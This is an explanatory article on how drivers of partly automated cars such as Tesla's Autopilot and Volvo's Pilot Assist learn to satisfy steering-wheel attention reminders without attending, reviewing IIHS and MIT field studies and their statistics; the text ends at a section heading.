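# How drivers learn to satisfy attention reminders without paying attention in partly automated cars

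## How attention reminders in partly automated cars work

Attention reminders are alerts that a partly automated car gives when its sensors stop detecting signs that the driver is taking part in the driving. Partly automated systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, Volvo's Pilot Assist and Cadillac's Super Cruise, control both steering and speed, but the driver must supervise at all times. A reminder prompts the driver to hold or turn the steering wheel, or to look back at the road, and it becomes louder and more conspicuous if the driver does nothing. Field studies have found that within weeks drivers learn how the reminders behave, do just enough to stop them and spend more time on other things.

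SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). Partial automation is Level 2. It combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows the car behind slower traffic, with lane centring, which steers the car towards the middle of its lane. Together they can keep a car moving along a highway for miles without help, so people can easily mistake it for a car that drives itself. PAVE's handout on the levels, *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), explains that under SAE's definitions you are still driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". This changes only at Level 3. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, summarises Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor" and Level 3 as "System drives", with the person taking over on request.

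The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the Level 2 driver's job in its 2020 report on a fatal Tesla crash in Mountain View, California. The driver must monitor the automation, keep track of the traffic, understand what the system cannot do and be ready to take full control at any moment.

Drivers using cruise control still need to watch the road because the car can speed up towards a stopped vehicle. This can happen when the car it is following changes lanes to avoid that vehicle. The cruise control no longer has a moving car to follow, so it accelerates towards its set speed. Tesla's manual, which the NTSB excerpted, warns that the cruise control may not brake in this situation, especially above 50 mph. Consumer Reports described such a crash. A Tesla Model S was following another vehicle in a carpool lane, the other vehicle moved over, and the Tesla began accelerating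 from 21 mph towards a set speed of 80 mph. Autopilot detected a fire truck stopped in the lane 0.49 seconds before impact, and the car hit it at 30.9 mph. A driver looking ahead might have braked in time, but this one told investigators that he did not see the truck until after the crash.

### Why supervising is hard

People are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right, and psychologists have known this since Norman Mackworth's studies of radar operators in the 1940s. When people watch for a rare signal, they miss more of the signals as time goes on, an effect called the vigilance decrement. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), a review of research on partly automated driving, reports that most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off. The decline is more likely when the task demands little and when the person rarely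 has to act.

Drivers using partial automation on a highway rarely need to act. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of one advanced system on real roads in which the driver needed to interact with the car only once every 150 to 250 miles, or about every two to four hours at 65 mph. They give two explanations for why attention lapses in between. One is passive fatigue, in which holding attention on an undemanding task still depletes it. The other is mind-wandering, which may be partly a defence against boredom.

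Attention may decline even without a long drive. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, an experiment that measured attention through brain responses, found two kinds of loss. One can begin early in an automated drive, and the paper attributes it to the low demand of automated driving. The other builds up over a long drive whether or not the car is automated.

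McWilliams and Ward deliberately left out studies in which drivers did secondary tasks, such as using a phone or eating, so their review covers people who were trying to watch the road. Drivers on an ordinary commute, however, have a phone within reach and nobody in the car to tell them to leave it alone. A reminder therefore has to regain the attention of drivers whose minds have drifted and deter drivers who have decided to answer a message. A design that works for one group may not work for the other.

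### From the sensor to the lockout

The best-documented reminder is the one in the 2020 Tesla Model 3, because researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) filmed 14 people using it for a month. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes its stages in detail. The cars ran software from 2021 and 2022.

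The Model 3 had a sensor that measured torque, or turning force, on the steering wheel as a sign that the driver's hands were on it. According to an older Tesla manual for the Model 3, Autosteer, the lane-centring half of Autopilot, detects hands by light resistance as the wheel turns, or by the driver turning the wheel very gently, without enough force to take back control. The car also had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not use it for monitoring at the time.

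A sensor that measures torque can miss hands that are on the wheel. One hand hanging from the side of the wheel turns it slightly, but the forces from two hands resting evenly can cancel out. In its 2017 report on an earlier fatal Tesla crash, in Williston, Florida, the NTSB wrote that the weight of the hands was enough to register. In the Mountain View report, it acknowledged that hands can rest on the wheel without registering. About half of the Model 3 drivers' first reminders came while they had at least one hand on the wheel, which fits the later view.

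Next comes a timer. Autopilot counts how long the sensor has gone without registering the driver, and when the count reaches a limit the first alert appears. The time a driver can go without the required behaviour before that happens is the alert-free interval. It varies. For the software in the Mountain View car, the NTSB listed the things that set it:

- the car's speed
- whether there was a vehicle ahead
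- sideways acceleration, as in a curve
- the type of road
- the driver's use of the pedals
- system errors, which brought an immediate warning
- other circumstances, such as a construction zone

On a divided highway, above 45 mph and behind another car, the interval before a hands-off warning was three minutes, long enough to travel more than three miles at 65 mph. The Williston car, with software from 2016, had allowed between one and five minutes above 45 mph. At lower speeds it gave no hands-off warning except on sufficiently sharp curves. Tesla shortened the wait before warnings after the Mountain View crash. The precise rules in newer cars are proprietary, and IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes the wait in the 2020 Model 3 only as "a short time".

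Suppose a driver in the Model 3 lets go of the wheel, picks up a phone and keeps looking at it. Mueller and colleagues coded what happens next as four stages, A1 to A4.

| Stage | On the central screen | Sound | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Small icon of grey hands on a wheel, a message to apply slight turning force, a flashing blue light | None | Carries on |
| A2 | The hands turn red and the light flashes faster | One short tone | Carries on |
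| A3 | As in A2, with the light flashing faster still | Two short tones | Carries on |
| A4 | Large icon of red hands in the centre, with a notice that Autosteer is unavailable for the rest of the drive | Continuous tone | Slows down and locks the driver out |

A1 is the first-stage alert, and anything beyond it is an escalated alert. A1 lasted about 15 seconds at most and A2 about 10, while A3 led to A4 so quickly that no sequence in the study ended at A3. In three sequences, Autopilot skipped the stages in between and went straight from the silent message to the lockout. The timing resembles that of the Mountain View software, in which the first chime came 15 seconds after the visual warning, the second 10 seconds later and the slowdown 5 seconds after that. A driver who ignored every warning would have travelled for 30 seconds between the first flash and the first braking, which is more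 than half a mile at 65 mph.

Mueller and colleagues explain that designers often start with mild reminders and make them more intense, to limit annoyance and avoid startling drivers into swerving or braking hard. A driver who is looking elsewhere can miss a silent message on a screen, so the later stages add sound. A4 adds a physical consequence for drivers who ignore the sound. The car slows while continuing to steer within its lane, and after the driver takes over, Autopilot will not switch on again for the rest of the trip, which is known as a lockout.

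The driver can end the sequence at any point before that with an accepted response. The on-screen message mentions only turning force, and most drivers did nudge the steering wheel, usually with a hand and occasionally with a knee. But Autopilot also stopped the alert when drivers pressed the turn-signal or gear stalk or turned a scroll wheel, one of the small thumb-operated dials on the steering wheel that change the cruising speed and following distance and can also control the central display. None of these responses requires the driver to look at the road, and a driver can turn the scroll wheel with one thumb while holding a phone in the other hand.

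According to Tesla, once Autosteer detects the driver's hands, the message disappears and normal operation resumes. The hands-off count then restarts, giving the driver another interval without alerts. In the Mountain View software, using the turn signal, the cruise control lever or any button on the steering wheel also reset the count, so a driver who did this early enough would never see a message.

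The NTSB found that the driver of the Williston car could have restarted the warning sequence repeatedly just by touching the wheel. Tesla had tightened the rules by 2018, so that three audible alerts within an hour made Autosteer unavailable until the driver switched the car off and on again. Silent alerts did not count towards the three. Mueller and colleagues describe a sequence for the 2020 car in which A1 also carries no penalty. A driver who answers every silent message promptly can therefore receive dozens of them and keep Autopilot running.

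Tesla has since changed the system. CarExpert, an Australian car site, reported that Tesla recalled about two million US vehicles in December 2023, after the regulator found that Autopilot's limits were not strict enough to prevent misuse, and sent out a software update with more alerts. The basic arrangement remains, and *Autosteer*, a page of the current Model 3 manual, still describes the feature as hands-on and lists ignored reminders among the things that cancel it.

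### What the car measures in place of attention

No step in this sequence depends on the driver's attention, because no car on the market can measure it. As Mueller and colleagues point out, a vehicle can only infer engagement from behaviour, such as where the driver's hands are or where their eyes point. The behaviour a car measures as a stand-in for attention is its engagement proxy. In the 2020 Model 3, the proxy was turning force on the wheel, plus the few button presses that the car treated as equivalent. Some other cars use touch-sensitive steering wheels, and some use cameras that follow the driver's head or eyes, which is a closer proxy but still doesn't measure attention directly.

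Steering force was a reasonable choice because, in a car without automation, it is decent evidence that somebody is driving. A driver who stops steering such a car soon leaves the lane. Lane centring weakens that evidence because it keeps the car in its lane even when the driver isn't steering. In 2017 the NTSB called the driver's interaction with the wheel a "surrogate means" of judging engagement. In 2020 Ensar Becic, an NTSB specialist, told the board that steering torque is "a poor surrogate measure", the television station WHDH reported.

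The proxy can be wrong in both directions. A driver who is watching the road with relaxed hands gets a reminder he doesn't need. More seriously, a driver whose mind is elsewhere can satisfy the sensor. The Mountain View crash is close to an example of the second kind of error. The car's log shows that Autosteer turned left, towards the end of a concrete barrier, 5.9 seconds before impact, and the sensor stopped detecting the driver's hands for the last time at about the same moment. A strategy game was open in the foreground on his phone, and the NTSB concluded that it had most likely distracted him. Autopilot had given him two reminders in the last 19 minutes of the drive, one of which reached the audible stage. But six seconds without torque was far short of the timer's three-minute limit, so it did not trigger another reminder.

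This kind of proxy allows minimal compliance, which means doing only what stops the reminder and then returning to what one was doing. Responding at A1 takes about a second and carries no penalty, while letting the sequence continue brings noise and eventually the loss of Autopilot, so a driver who wants to keep using a phone has good reason to respond fast and then look down again. The Model 3 drivers moved in this direction over the month, with more first-stage alerts and fewer escalated ones. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, attributed this to training, saying that people who are taught that attention means "nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do just that. The torque sensor cannot distinguish minimal compliance from real attention, since an attentive driver responds with the same nudge, and it took cameras in the cabin to see the difference.

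Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once somebody uses it to control people. Those people learn to produce the measure directly, with or without the thing it used to indicate. Whether the law applies to the way drivers adapt to attention reminders depends on how well a nudge of the wheel tracked attention to begin with, and whether it tracked attention any worse once drivers had learned what the nudge was for.

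## The month-long study of new Tesla Autopilot users

To test whether nudging the wheel became a weaker sign of attention over time, Mueller and colleagues filmed 14 drivers who had never used partial automation as they got used to the reminders. Each driver received a Tesla Model 3 to use as a personal car for a month. Twelve were men, and ages ranged from 25 to 58. When the car was delivered, each driver had half an hour of instruction while parked and an hour of practice on the road.

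Cameras filmed the driver's face, the area around the driver's seat, the central display and the road ahead, while another recorder logged data from the car. The 14 people drove a total of 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. This count treats a first-stage alert and any escalation of it as one reminder.

Annotators watched only the video around each reminder, from 10 seconds before the first alert to 10 seconds after the last one. They went through each clip frame by frame, noting where the driver was looking, how many hands were touching the wheel and what else the driver was doing. A second annotator rechecked a random 30% of the clips, and a third rechecked another 10%. All of the study's findings about hands, eyes and phones come from these clips, which total about 25 hours. If the drivers averaged 60 mph (the paper doesn't give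 their speeds), they spent about 200 hours on Autopilot, so the clips cover roughly an eighth of that time. The clips are also not typical of the driving, because each one surrounds a moment when the sensor had failed to register the driver for some time.

In an earlier survey, regular users of these systems had described reminders as mildly annoying and lockouts as far worse. Before looking at the data, the researchers thought such drivers might learn how long they could do other things before the car moved on to the stages they disliked most. Drivers would then disengage from driving more often but for shorter periods, which should produce more first-stage alerts and fewer escalated ones.

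The detailed figures come from the September 2024 preprint. Mueller and colleagues published the study in *Transportation Research Part F* in May 2025 with nearly identical wording in the abstract, including the figures of 14 drivers and 16 lockouts.

### More reminders and fewer escalations

Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage alerts per 1,000 Autopilot miles rose by 26% and escalated alerts fell by 64%.

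| Week | First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | Length of a first-stage alert | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 3.45 seconds | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 3.00 seconds | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 3.00 seconds | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 3.08 seconds | 1 |

The lockouts are raw counts, while the other columns are estimates from statistical models that allow each driver a different starting level. Drivers got first-stage alerts more often over time, going from one every 3.8 miles to one every 3.0 miles, but got escalated alerts less often, going from one about every 240 miles to one about every 670.

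The rise in first-stage alerts is much more certain than the fall in escalated alerts. The rise is based on 793 alerts in week 1 and 1,104 in week 4, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 38%. There were only 38 escalated alerts in week 1 and nine in week 4, so the true fall could be anywhere from 23% to 83%. The declines in weeks 2 and 3 were small enough to be due to chance.

A separate analysis of the 2,485 alerts for which the video showed everything the annotators needed found a similar pattern. The odds that an alert would escalate fell by about a third each week. They were about 9% higher for every extra 10 percentage points of time the driver spent on secondary tasks, and 15% lower for every extra 10 points with both hands on the wheel. However, only 30 of these alerts escalated.

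It is unclear how many of the 14 drivers changed in this way. IIHS wrote in its press release that "many drivers" quickly mastered the timing of the reminders, but the study reports averages, and a few people may have had a large effect on them. Drivers received an average of 276 reminders each, with a standard deviation of 381, so some received far more than others. Mueller and colleagues modeled all the drivers as sharing the same trend, which gave those with the most alerts the most influence on it. They don't give trends for individual drivers, and they write that "some drivers" let go of the wheel sooner after an alert.

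### What drivers did with their hands

The share of time around first-stage alerts that drivers spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points from week 1 to week 4. The share with one hand on the wheel fell by 26 points, and the share with two hands fell by 7. These are large changes over three weeks in the one behavior that Autopilot's sensor was meant to check.

Many of the reminders went to drivers who were already holding the wheel, as Tesla instructs. Over the whole month, drivers had at least one hand on the wheel before 52% of first-stage alerts. A hand was on the wheel at the start of 80% of all reminders in week 1 and 43% in week 4. New drivers who held the wheel as instructed still got reminders because a resting hand often did not turn it enough to register. They might reasonably conclude that holding the wheel was pointless and that only nudging it counted. This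 is a guess, because the drivers were paid to give an interview after their month but the paper doesn't report what they said.

Part of the measured increase in hands-off time could also arise because the clips cover only the periods around alerts. For example, a driver might learn in the first week to hang one hand from the side of the wheel so that the sensor detects its weight. That driver would stop getting reminders while holding the wheel. Most of the remaining reminders would come while both hands were off, so the share of hands-off time in the clips would rise even if the driver let go no more often than before.

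Judging by the weekly rates, this seems to be only part of the explanation. Applying the 80% and 43% shares to the rates of first-stage alerts gives a fall in alerts with a hand on the wheel from roughly 210 to 140 per 1,000 miles, and a rise in alerts with both hands off from roughly 50 to 190. The fall partly offset the rise, so the overall rate increased by only 26%. Drivers seem to have got better at avoiding needless reminders, but they also let go of the wheel long enough to trigger a reminder over three times as often.

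Changes to Tesla's software may also have influenced the results. The cars ran 12 versions during the study, and Mueller and colleagues did not examine whether the updates affected what drivers did. If an update shortened the alert-free interval partway through a driver's month, that driver would have received more alerts without behaving any differently. Such an update could not easily explain why drivers also let go of the wheel sooner after an alert.

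The study's best evidence of minimal compliance is how soon drivers let go of the wheel after an alert. In 37% of the clips, the driver took both hands off the wheel within 10 seconds of the alert stopping, after an average of 1.60 seconds. By week 4, drivers were letting go 1.09 seconds sooner than in week 1 (confidence interval 0.53 to 1.63 seconds). Drivers who let go that quickly probably put a hand on the wheel to stop the alert, with no plan to start steering.

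How drivers stopped the alerts fits this too, though less clearly. They moved the steering wheel in 66% of cases. These include 126 alerts, or 3% of the total, that drivers ended by moving the wheel with a knee or another part of the body, and a driver who steers with a knee may well have both hands busy. Drivers used the scroll wheels in 14% of cases. This is more ambiguous, since an attentive driver might use a scroll wheel because it is the easiest way to clear a message, or might have wanted to change speed anyway. Drivers used a stalk only 21 times, and in 19% of cases the annotators couldn't tell what had ended the alert.

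The reminders got some drivers to put their hands back on the wheel. In the 10 seconds before a first-stage alert, drivers had no hands on the wheel an estimated 48% of the time. This fell to 40% during the alert and 35% in the 10 seconds after it. The study can't show how long the improvement lasted, because the clips end 10 seconds after the alert.

### What drivers looked at

Reminders are meant to get the driver to supervise the car, which mostly means watching the road. First-stage alerts had a different effect on where drivers looked than on what they did with their hands.

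| Share of time around a first-stage alert | 10 seconds before | During the alert | 10 seconds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hands on the wheel | 48% | 40% | 35% |
| Eyes on the road, windows or mirrors | 77% | 56% | 74% |
| Eyes off the road, other than on the display | 11% | 12% | 9% |

During the alert, drivers looked at the road less. The message appears on the central display, the car's only screen, so drivers have to look there to read it. The share of time they spent looking at the display rose from 12% to 32%. An average first-stage alert lasted about three seconds, so each one reduced the time spent watching the road by roughly two-thirds of a second. That is a small loss, but by the end of the month it happened to a typical driver every three miles, often when the driver didn't need a reminder.

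After the alert, drivers had more hands on the wheel than before it, but they watched the road slightly less, for 74% of the time. Their attention to the road didn't improve partly because they had already been watching it for most of the 10 seconds before the alert. Even so, the share of time they spent looking down or over a shoulder fell only from 11% to 9%.

Time spent on secondary tasks changed about as little. Drivers spent 26% of the time on them before a first-stage alert and 23% after it. Escalated alerts come with sound, in some cases a continuous alarm. Drivers spent 49% of the time on secondary tasks before these alerts and 47% in the 10 seconds after them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

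These results support the remark by Harkey, the IIHS president, about drivers who learn to nudge the wheel. His phrase "every few seconds" exaggerates how often drivers had to do this, since first-stage alerts came about three miles apart. But he was right that nudging worked, because it ended the alert whether or not the driver looked up. Over the month, drivers also became quicker to take their hands away again.

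Around first-stage alerts, the share of time that drivers spent watching the road must have stayed almost the same between week 1 and week 4. Glances off the road rose by 9 percentage points, but glances at the display fell by 8 points. The study counts the display separately from both the road and everything off the road, and these three categories account for practically all of the drivers' time. IIHS should therefore have read the change more carefully than it did in its release, which says that drivers looked away from the road more often as they learned how the reminders worked.

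Drivers replaced glances at the screen with glances down or over the shoulder. A person new to the Model 3 has to find the speed, the navigation and Autopilot's status on a single large screen, and probably needs to look at it less after a few weeks. If looking at the display counts as part of driving, the drivers became more distracted, but the time they spent looking through the windscreen changed very little, at least around first-stage alerts. Around escalated alerts, the estimated share of time spent looking at the road was 23 points lower in week 4, but so few clips were usable that this could be chance.

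The figures for secondary tasks have a similar weakness. Around first-stage alerts, the time that drivers spent on tasks unrelated to driving rose by 9 percentage points over the month. The researchers sorted these tasks into groups:

- Visual-manual tasks, such as handling a phone, eating or grooming, appeared in 46% of the clips.
- Voice-based tasks, which include talking to a passenger, appeared in 16%.
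- Manual tasks, such as holding a phone or talking on a handheld one, appeared in 9%.
- Reading something other than the display, without touching it, appeared in only two clips.

Some groups were too small to analyse over time, so the researchers combined them. The rise of 9 points could therefore be mostly phone use, or it could include a good deal of conversation, which at least leaves the eyes free. The figure also leaves out some distraction, such as searching for a song on the display, because the cameras could not show what a driver was doing on the display and the researchers counted all use of it as related to driving.

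### Whether drivers responded faster

The evidence is mixed for the abstract's claim that people "learned to respond quicker to alerts". The estimated length of first-stage alerts fell from 3.45 seconds in week 1 to 3.00 in week 2 and stayed close to that for the rest of the month. But when drivers had both hands off the wheel at the start of an alert, they got no faster at putting a hand back, taking 2.77 seconds in week 1 and 2.81 seconds in week 4.

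So the saving of about 0.4 seconds came from somewhere else. The measure of reaching time leaves out drivers who already had a hand on the wheel when the alert began, and in week 1 that was the great majority. These drivers may have needed a few days to understand the message, since an instruction to apply a slight turning force is puzzling to somebody already holding the wheel. Once they knew that a small tug was enough, they could respond immediately. The timing fits this explanation, because the whole improvement came between the first week and the second. Drivers may also have learned to nudge the wheel more firmly, so that the sensor registered them as soon as the hand arrived.

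Drivers let alerts escalate less often over the month, but escalated alerts did not become significantly shorter. They lasted an estimated 15.6 seconds in week 1 and 16.3 seconds in week 4.

This limits what the study can show about timing. A driver can answer a message within three seconds of its appearance just by noticing it, without knowing how long the car will wait. To show that drivers had learned the length of the alert-free interval, the researchers would have needed to analyse what drivers did between alerts, which they did not do. They could have checked, for example, whether people picked up a phone soon after a nudge had restarted the timer, or put it down shortly before the next message was due. That drivers let go of the wheel more quickly is consistent with their knowing they had some free time, but the paper's title, which refers to "windows of opportunity", goes a little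 further than that.

### What happened outside the clips

A driver who has learned the timing well can nudge the wheel every couple of minutes without waiting for the message. With no alert, there is no clip for the annotators to code, so the study does not capture the most complete form of the behaviour it set out to measure. Such drivers would also get fewer first-stage alerts as they became more skilled, so if some of the 14 drove like this, the 26% understates how much the group learned.

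Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the study also doesn't show how distracted the drivers were over a whole trip. Their clips don't show whether drivers who spent more time on a phone around alerts also spent more time on it between alerts. Mueller and colleagues also did not compare the clips with how the same people drove when Autopilot was off. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for people driving a Volvo in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*.

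The drivers were also learning to use a new car and a new driving system at the same time. Some of the changes over the month may have come from getting used to the Model 3, as the glances at its display suggest. Mueller and colleagues point out that new owners are normally in this situation, and that the results describe them better than experienced owners. They do not know whether the drivers' behaviour had settled by week 4 or was still changing. At the time of the preprint, the MIT group was following Tesla owners in their own cars over longer periods to find out.

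Much of the video was unusable, partly because it was too dark or the driver wore dark sunglasses. Of the 3,786 clips of first-stage alerts, 1,229 had no usable data on where the driver was looking, and 704 had none on the hands. The problem was worse for escalated alerts, where 42 of the 72 had no glance data. Few of the remaining 30 can have happened at night. The researchers report that the patterns were much the same when they included the incomplete clips.

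### The lockouts and the case for the reminders

Mueller and colleagues expected few lockouts, if any, but found 16. One driver had 12 of them, another had two, and two more had one each. The weekly number fell from nine to one, and the researchers take this as a sign that losing Autopilot for the rest of a trip deters people, especially those prone to long lapses. That may well be true, but the fall largely reflects one driver's record, and the study can't separate the effect of the lockouts on that driver from the effect of a month's practice with the car.

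Three of the four drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, two of them within two seconds. The researchers suggest that slowing the car might not be enough for such drivers without the lockout that follows. They add that the drivers may have missed or misunderstood the on-screen notice, since many owners of cars with a lockout misunderstand how it works.

The better evidence that reminders work comes from alerts that escalated but ended before a lockout. In the 72 sequences that escalated, the silent stage lasted 13 seconds on average, so these drivers had either missed the message or ignored it. In 69 of these sequences, the car then sounded a single short tone. That stage lasted three seconds on average, and 56 of the 69 sequences ended there. The tone seems to have got a response from most of the drivers who had not responded to the silent message.

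Mueller and colleagues draw a fairly hopeful conclusion from results like these. They write that learning is neither good nor bad in itself, and that if drivers can learn a system's limits, they can also learn safer habits from a stricter system. Their data do show that drivers changed their behaviour when the car responded to it. Long sequences of ignored alerts became rare within a month, and nobody had to explain the penalties again after the first day. In the IIHS release, lead author Alexandra Mueller called the reminders "very effective" at changing behaviour and added that better safeguards were needed to make sure the change led to more attentive driving.

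The word "safer" goes beyond what the study measured. According to the paper, the analysis was not suited to assessing the consequences of disengagement. An escalated alert shows only that the sensor detected no turn of the wheel for a long time. When the driver's hands were visible on video, at least one was on the wheel before 67% of the escalated alerts. Some of the 64% fall may therefore come from drivers who were already holding the wheel and learned to tug it.

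It is also unclear whether inattention caused most of the lockouts. Mueller and colleagues suggest that people who use Autopilot properly will never be locked out, and ten of the 14 drivers had no lockouts during the month. But the driver's hands were visible on video in nine of the 16 lockouts, and in eight of those nine the driver was touching the wheel when the first alert appeared. Those drivers may have been absorbed in a phone, or they may have been watching the road and unsure how to respond to the alert. For 11 of the 16 lockouts, there is no usable record of where the driver was looking.

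## What other road studies show about distraction growing with use

Drivers could do more secondary tasks when a partly automated car is steering, and more still as they get used to it, simply because they trust the car more or are bored. An increase in distraction would not by itself show that they had learned to fit those tasks to the reminders, for example by looking down at a phone as soon as a nudge of the wheel has restarted the timer.

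Researchers can show that distraction grows only if they code what drivers do throughout their trips, with and without automation, over several weeks. They also need a record of the reminders to show that drivers time their distraction around them. A driver who has only grown careless should get more reminders of every kind, but Mueller and colleagues saw only the mild ones increase. Their Tesla trial had no comparison with manual driving. Most other road studies have one but report little or nothing about reminders.

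### The Volvo trials

The best evidence that distraction grows with use comes from another collaboration between IIHS and MIT's AgeLab. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist. The longer the drivers used the system, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone. They were no more disengaged with adaptive cruise control alone than when driving manually.

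After publishing *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), IIHS found errors in the coding of the Volvo video from this trial, and the researchers recoded all of it. IIHS wrote in its correction that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the beginning of the study. This seems to mix up two comparisons. In a later analysis of the same ten drivers, the figure of 17 compares Pilot Assist with manual driving in the second half of the month. The odds rose about tenfold from the drivers' first two weeks on Pilot Assist.

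That later analysis covers 29 drivers, including the original ten. Reagan and colleagues published it in the *Journal of Safety Research* in September 2025, and the detailed figures come from the preprint, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*. Volvo dealers had updated the software of the two test cars twice during routine maintenance, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups:

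- Group A (ten drivers) drove before either update.
- Group B (ten drivers) drove after an update in June 2017. A researcher who knew the cars found that lane centring now stayed on through tunnels, curves and exits where it used to drop out.
- Group C (nine drivers) drove after an update in July 2018 that made the hands-on-wheel reminders more insistent. The warning now showed two hands on a wheel and changed from amber to red, with repeated tones that became pulsing ones.

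Analysts coded hands and tasks throughout the usable video from limited-access roads at speeds above 25 mph. The video covered 139 hours and about 8,600 miles, most of it manual driving. Their main measure combined all visual-manual tasks, such as holding or using a phone, touching the car's controls, eating and grooming. Each cell in the table gives the figure for weeks 1 and 2, then for weeks 3 and 4.

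| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on Pilot Assist, whole group | 1.6, then 1.0 | 2.4, then 0.6 | 18.0, then 7.9 |
| Time on visual-manual tasks, Pilot Assist | 5.7%, then 18.8% | 7.4%, then 24.7% | 31.8%, then 33.7% |
| Time on visual-manual tasks, manual driving | 12.1%, then 16.8% | 12.8%, then 9.6% | 15.2%, then 18.7% |
| Time with both hands off, Pilot Assist | 0.5%, then 6.2% | 0.1%, then 0.0% | 1.5%, then 2.0% |

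Drivers in groups A and B at first did fewer tasks on Pilot Assist than in manual driving. By the second half of the month, they were doing more than three times as many as before. Group C spent about a third of its Pilot Assist time on tasks from the start, and this hardly changed.

Reagan and colleagues tested these differences with odds ratios. The odds of a task are the share of time drivers spend on it divided by the share they don't, so a task that takes up 20% of the time has odds of 1 to 4. An odds ratio of 2 would double those odds to 1 to 2, or 33% of the time. If a 95% confidence interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

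| Comparison | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, Pilot Assist against manual, weeks 1–2 | 0.51 (0.17–1.51) | 0.66 (0.26–1.70) | 2.25 (1.10–4.58) |
| Tasks, Pilot Assist against manual, weeks 3–4 | 1.21 (0.84–1.76) | 3.32 (2.03–5.45) | 1.34 (0.69–2.59) |
| Tasks on Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 against weeks 1–2 | 3.28 (0.96–11.2) | 4.37 (1.20–15.8) | 0.91 (0.69–1.21) |
| Hands off, Pilot Assist against manual, weeks 1–2 | 3.78 (1.40–10.2) | Too rare to estimate | 11.3 (5.52–23.2) |
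| Hands off, Pilot Assist against manual, weeks 3–4 | 17.4 (3.44–87.9) | Too rare to estimate | 8.44 (2.55–27.0) |
| Hands off on Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 against weeks 1–2 | 9.55 (2.73–33.4) | Too rare to estimate | 1.16 (0.26–5.14) |

These results are weaker than the headline figures suggest. Only group B showed a statistically clear rise over the month in the combined measure of tasks. Almost all of that rise came from eating, grooming and similar tasks, the odds of which rose nearly 24-fold. Group B's use of phones and in-car controls with Pilot Assist on fell. In group A, the clear increases were in eating and grooming and in driving with both hands off the wheel.

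Some of these numbers also come from very little driving. Group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a total of 36 minutes in weeks 3 and 4, so the 24-fold increase is based on about nine minutes of eating, grooming and similar activities. Two or three drivers eating breakfast could have produced much of that increase. Group A took both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of one hour, or just under four minutes.

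Some of the change was also unrelated to automation. Drivers in groups A and C did more secondary tasks in the second half of the month even when driving manually (odds ratios of 1.39 and 1.53, with neither confidence interval including 1). People probably relax in a borrowed car once they know where everything is. Some of the rise in secondary tasks in the Tesla trial may have the same cause.

### Why group C was distracted from the start

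Drivers in group C had the cars with the strongest reminders but did the most secondary tasks. Those reminders responded to steering force, and the drivers had both hands off the wheel for only 2% of their time on Pilot Assist. A person can hold a phone in one hand and the wheel in the other. The pattern was even clearer in group B, whose drivers spent a quarter of their later Pilot Assist time on secondary tasks while almost never letting go of the wheel. More insistent reminders to hold the wheel would do little to reduce this kind of distraction.

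The update may still have had its intended effect on hands-off driving. In weeks 3 and 4, hands-off episodes on Pilot Assist lasted an average of 11.1 seconds in group A and 3.8 seconds in group C. Volvo representatives told the researchers that they would expect shorter episodes because the updated system had a more noticeable reminder and let drivers steer more without switching lane centring off.

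Reagan and colleagues suggest that group C started so high because its drivers spent a lot of time on the kind of road where Pilot Assist performs well. The hours in the first table support this. In the first two weeks, an average driver in group C used Pilot Assist for two hours of coded driving, compared with about 10 minutes in group A and 15 in group B. The drivers in groups A and B did not reach 20 minutes each in the whole month. Group C may therefore have gone through the same change as the others within its first few days, too quickly for a comparison of two-week periods to show it. The paper doesn't give the day-by-day figures for group C that could settle this.

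The groups also differed in other ways that make it impossible to say what caused what:

- **Training:** Groups A and B heard overviews drawn largely from Volvo's own material, which stressed the system's limitations. Group C heard about its potential benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it before trying it.
- **Recruitment:** Groups A and B commuted five days a week with at least half an hour of highway driving each way. The researchers changed the rule for group C to at least 100 highway miles a week, and its drivers ended up with more than twice as many hours of coded driving.
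- **The drivers themselves:** Group C did somewhat more tasks than the others in manual driving too. Its drivers held a phone for 9.0% of all coded time, compared with 1.9% in group A and 0.8% in group B.

Group C had only nine drivers, so one person's habit can strongly affect its results. One driver steered with a leg for more than 20 seconds at a time at over 55 mph, with lane centring off, and accounted for 87% of the group's hands-off time on adaptive cruise control in weeks 3 and 4. Most of the group's phone use was holding a phone rather than typing on it, and the paper does not report how many of the nine did this.

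Drivers in this study also chose when to switch on Pilot Assist, which complicates every comparison with manual driving. Someone who wants to eat a sandwich might wait for an open stretch of highway and switch on Pilot Assist first, but they might have eaten on the same stretch without it. Manual driving includes more merging and heavy traffic, when few people would try to eat.

### The same commute with and without automation

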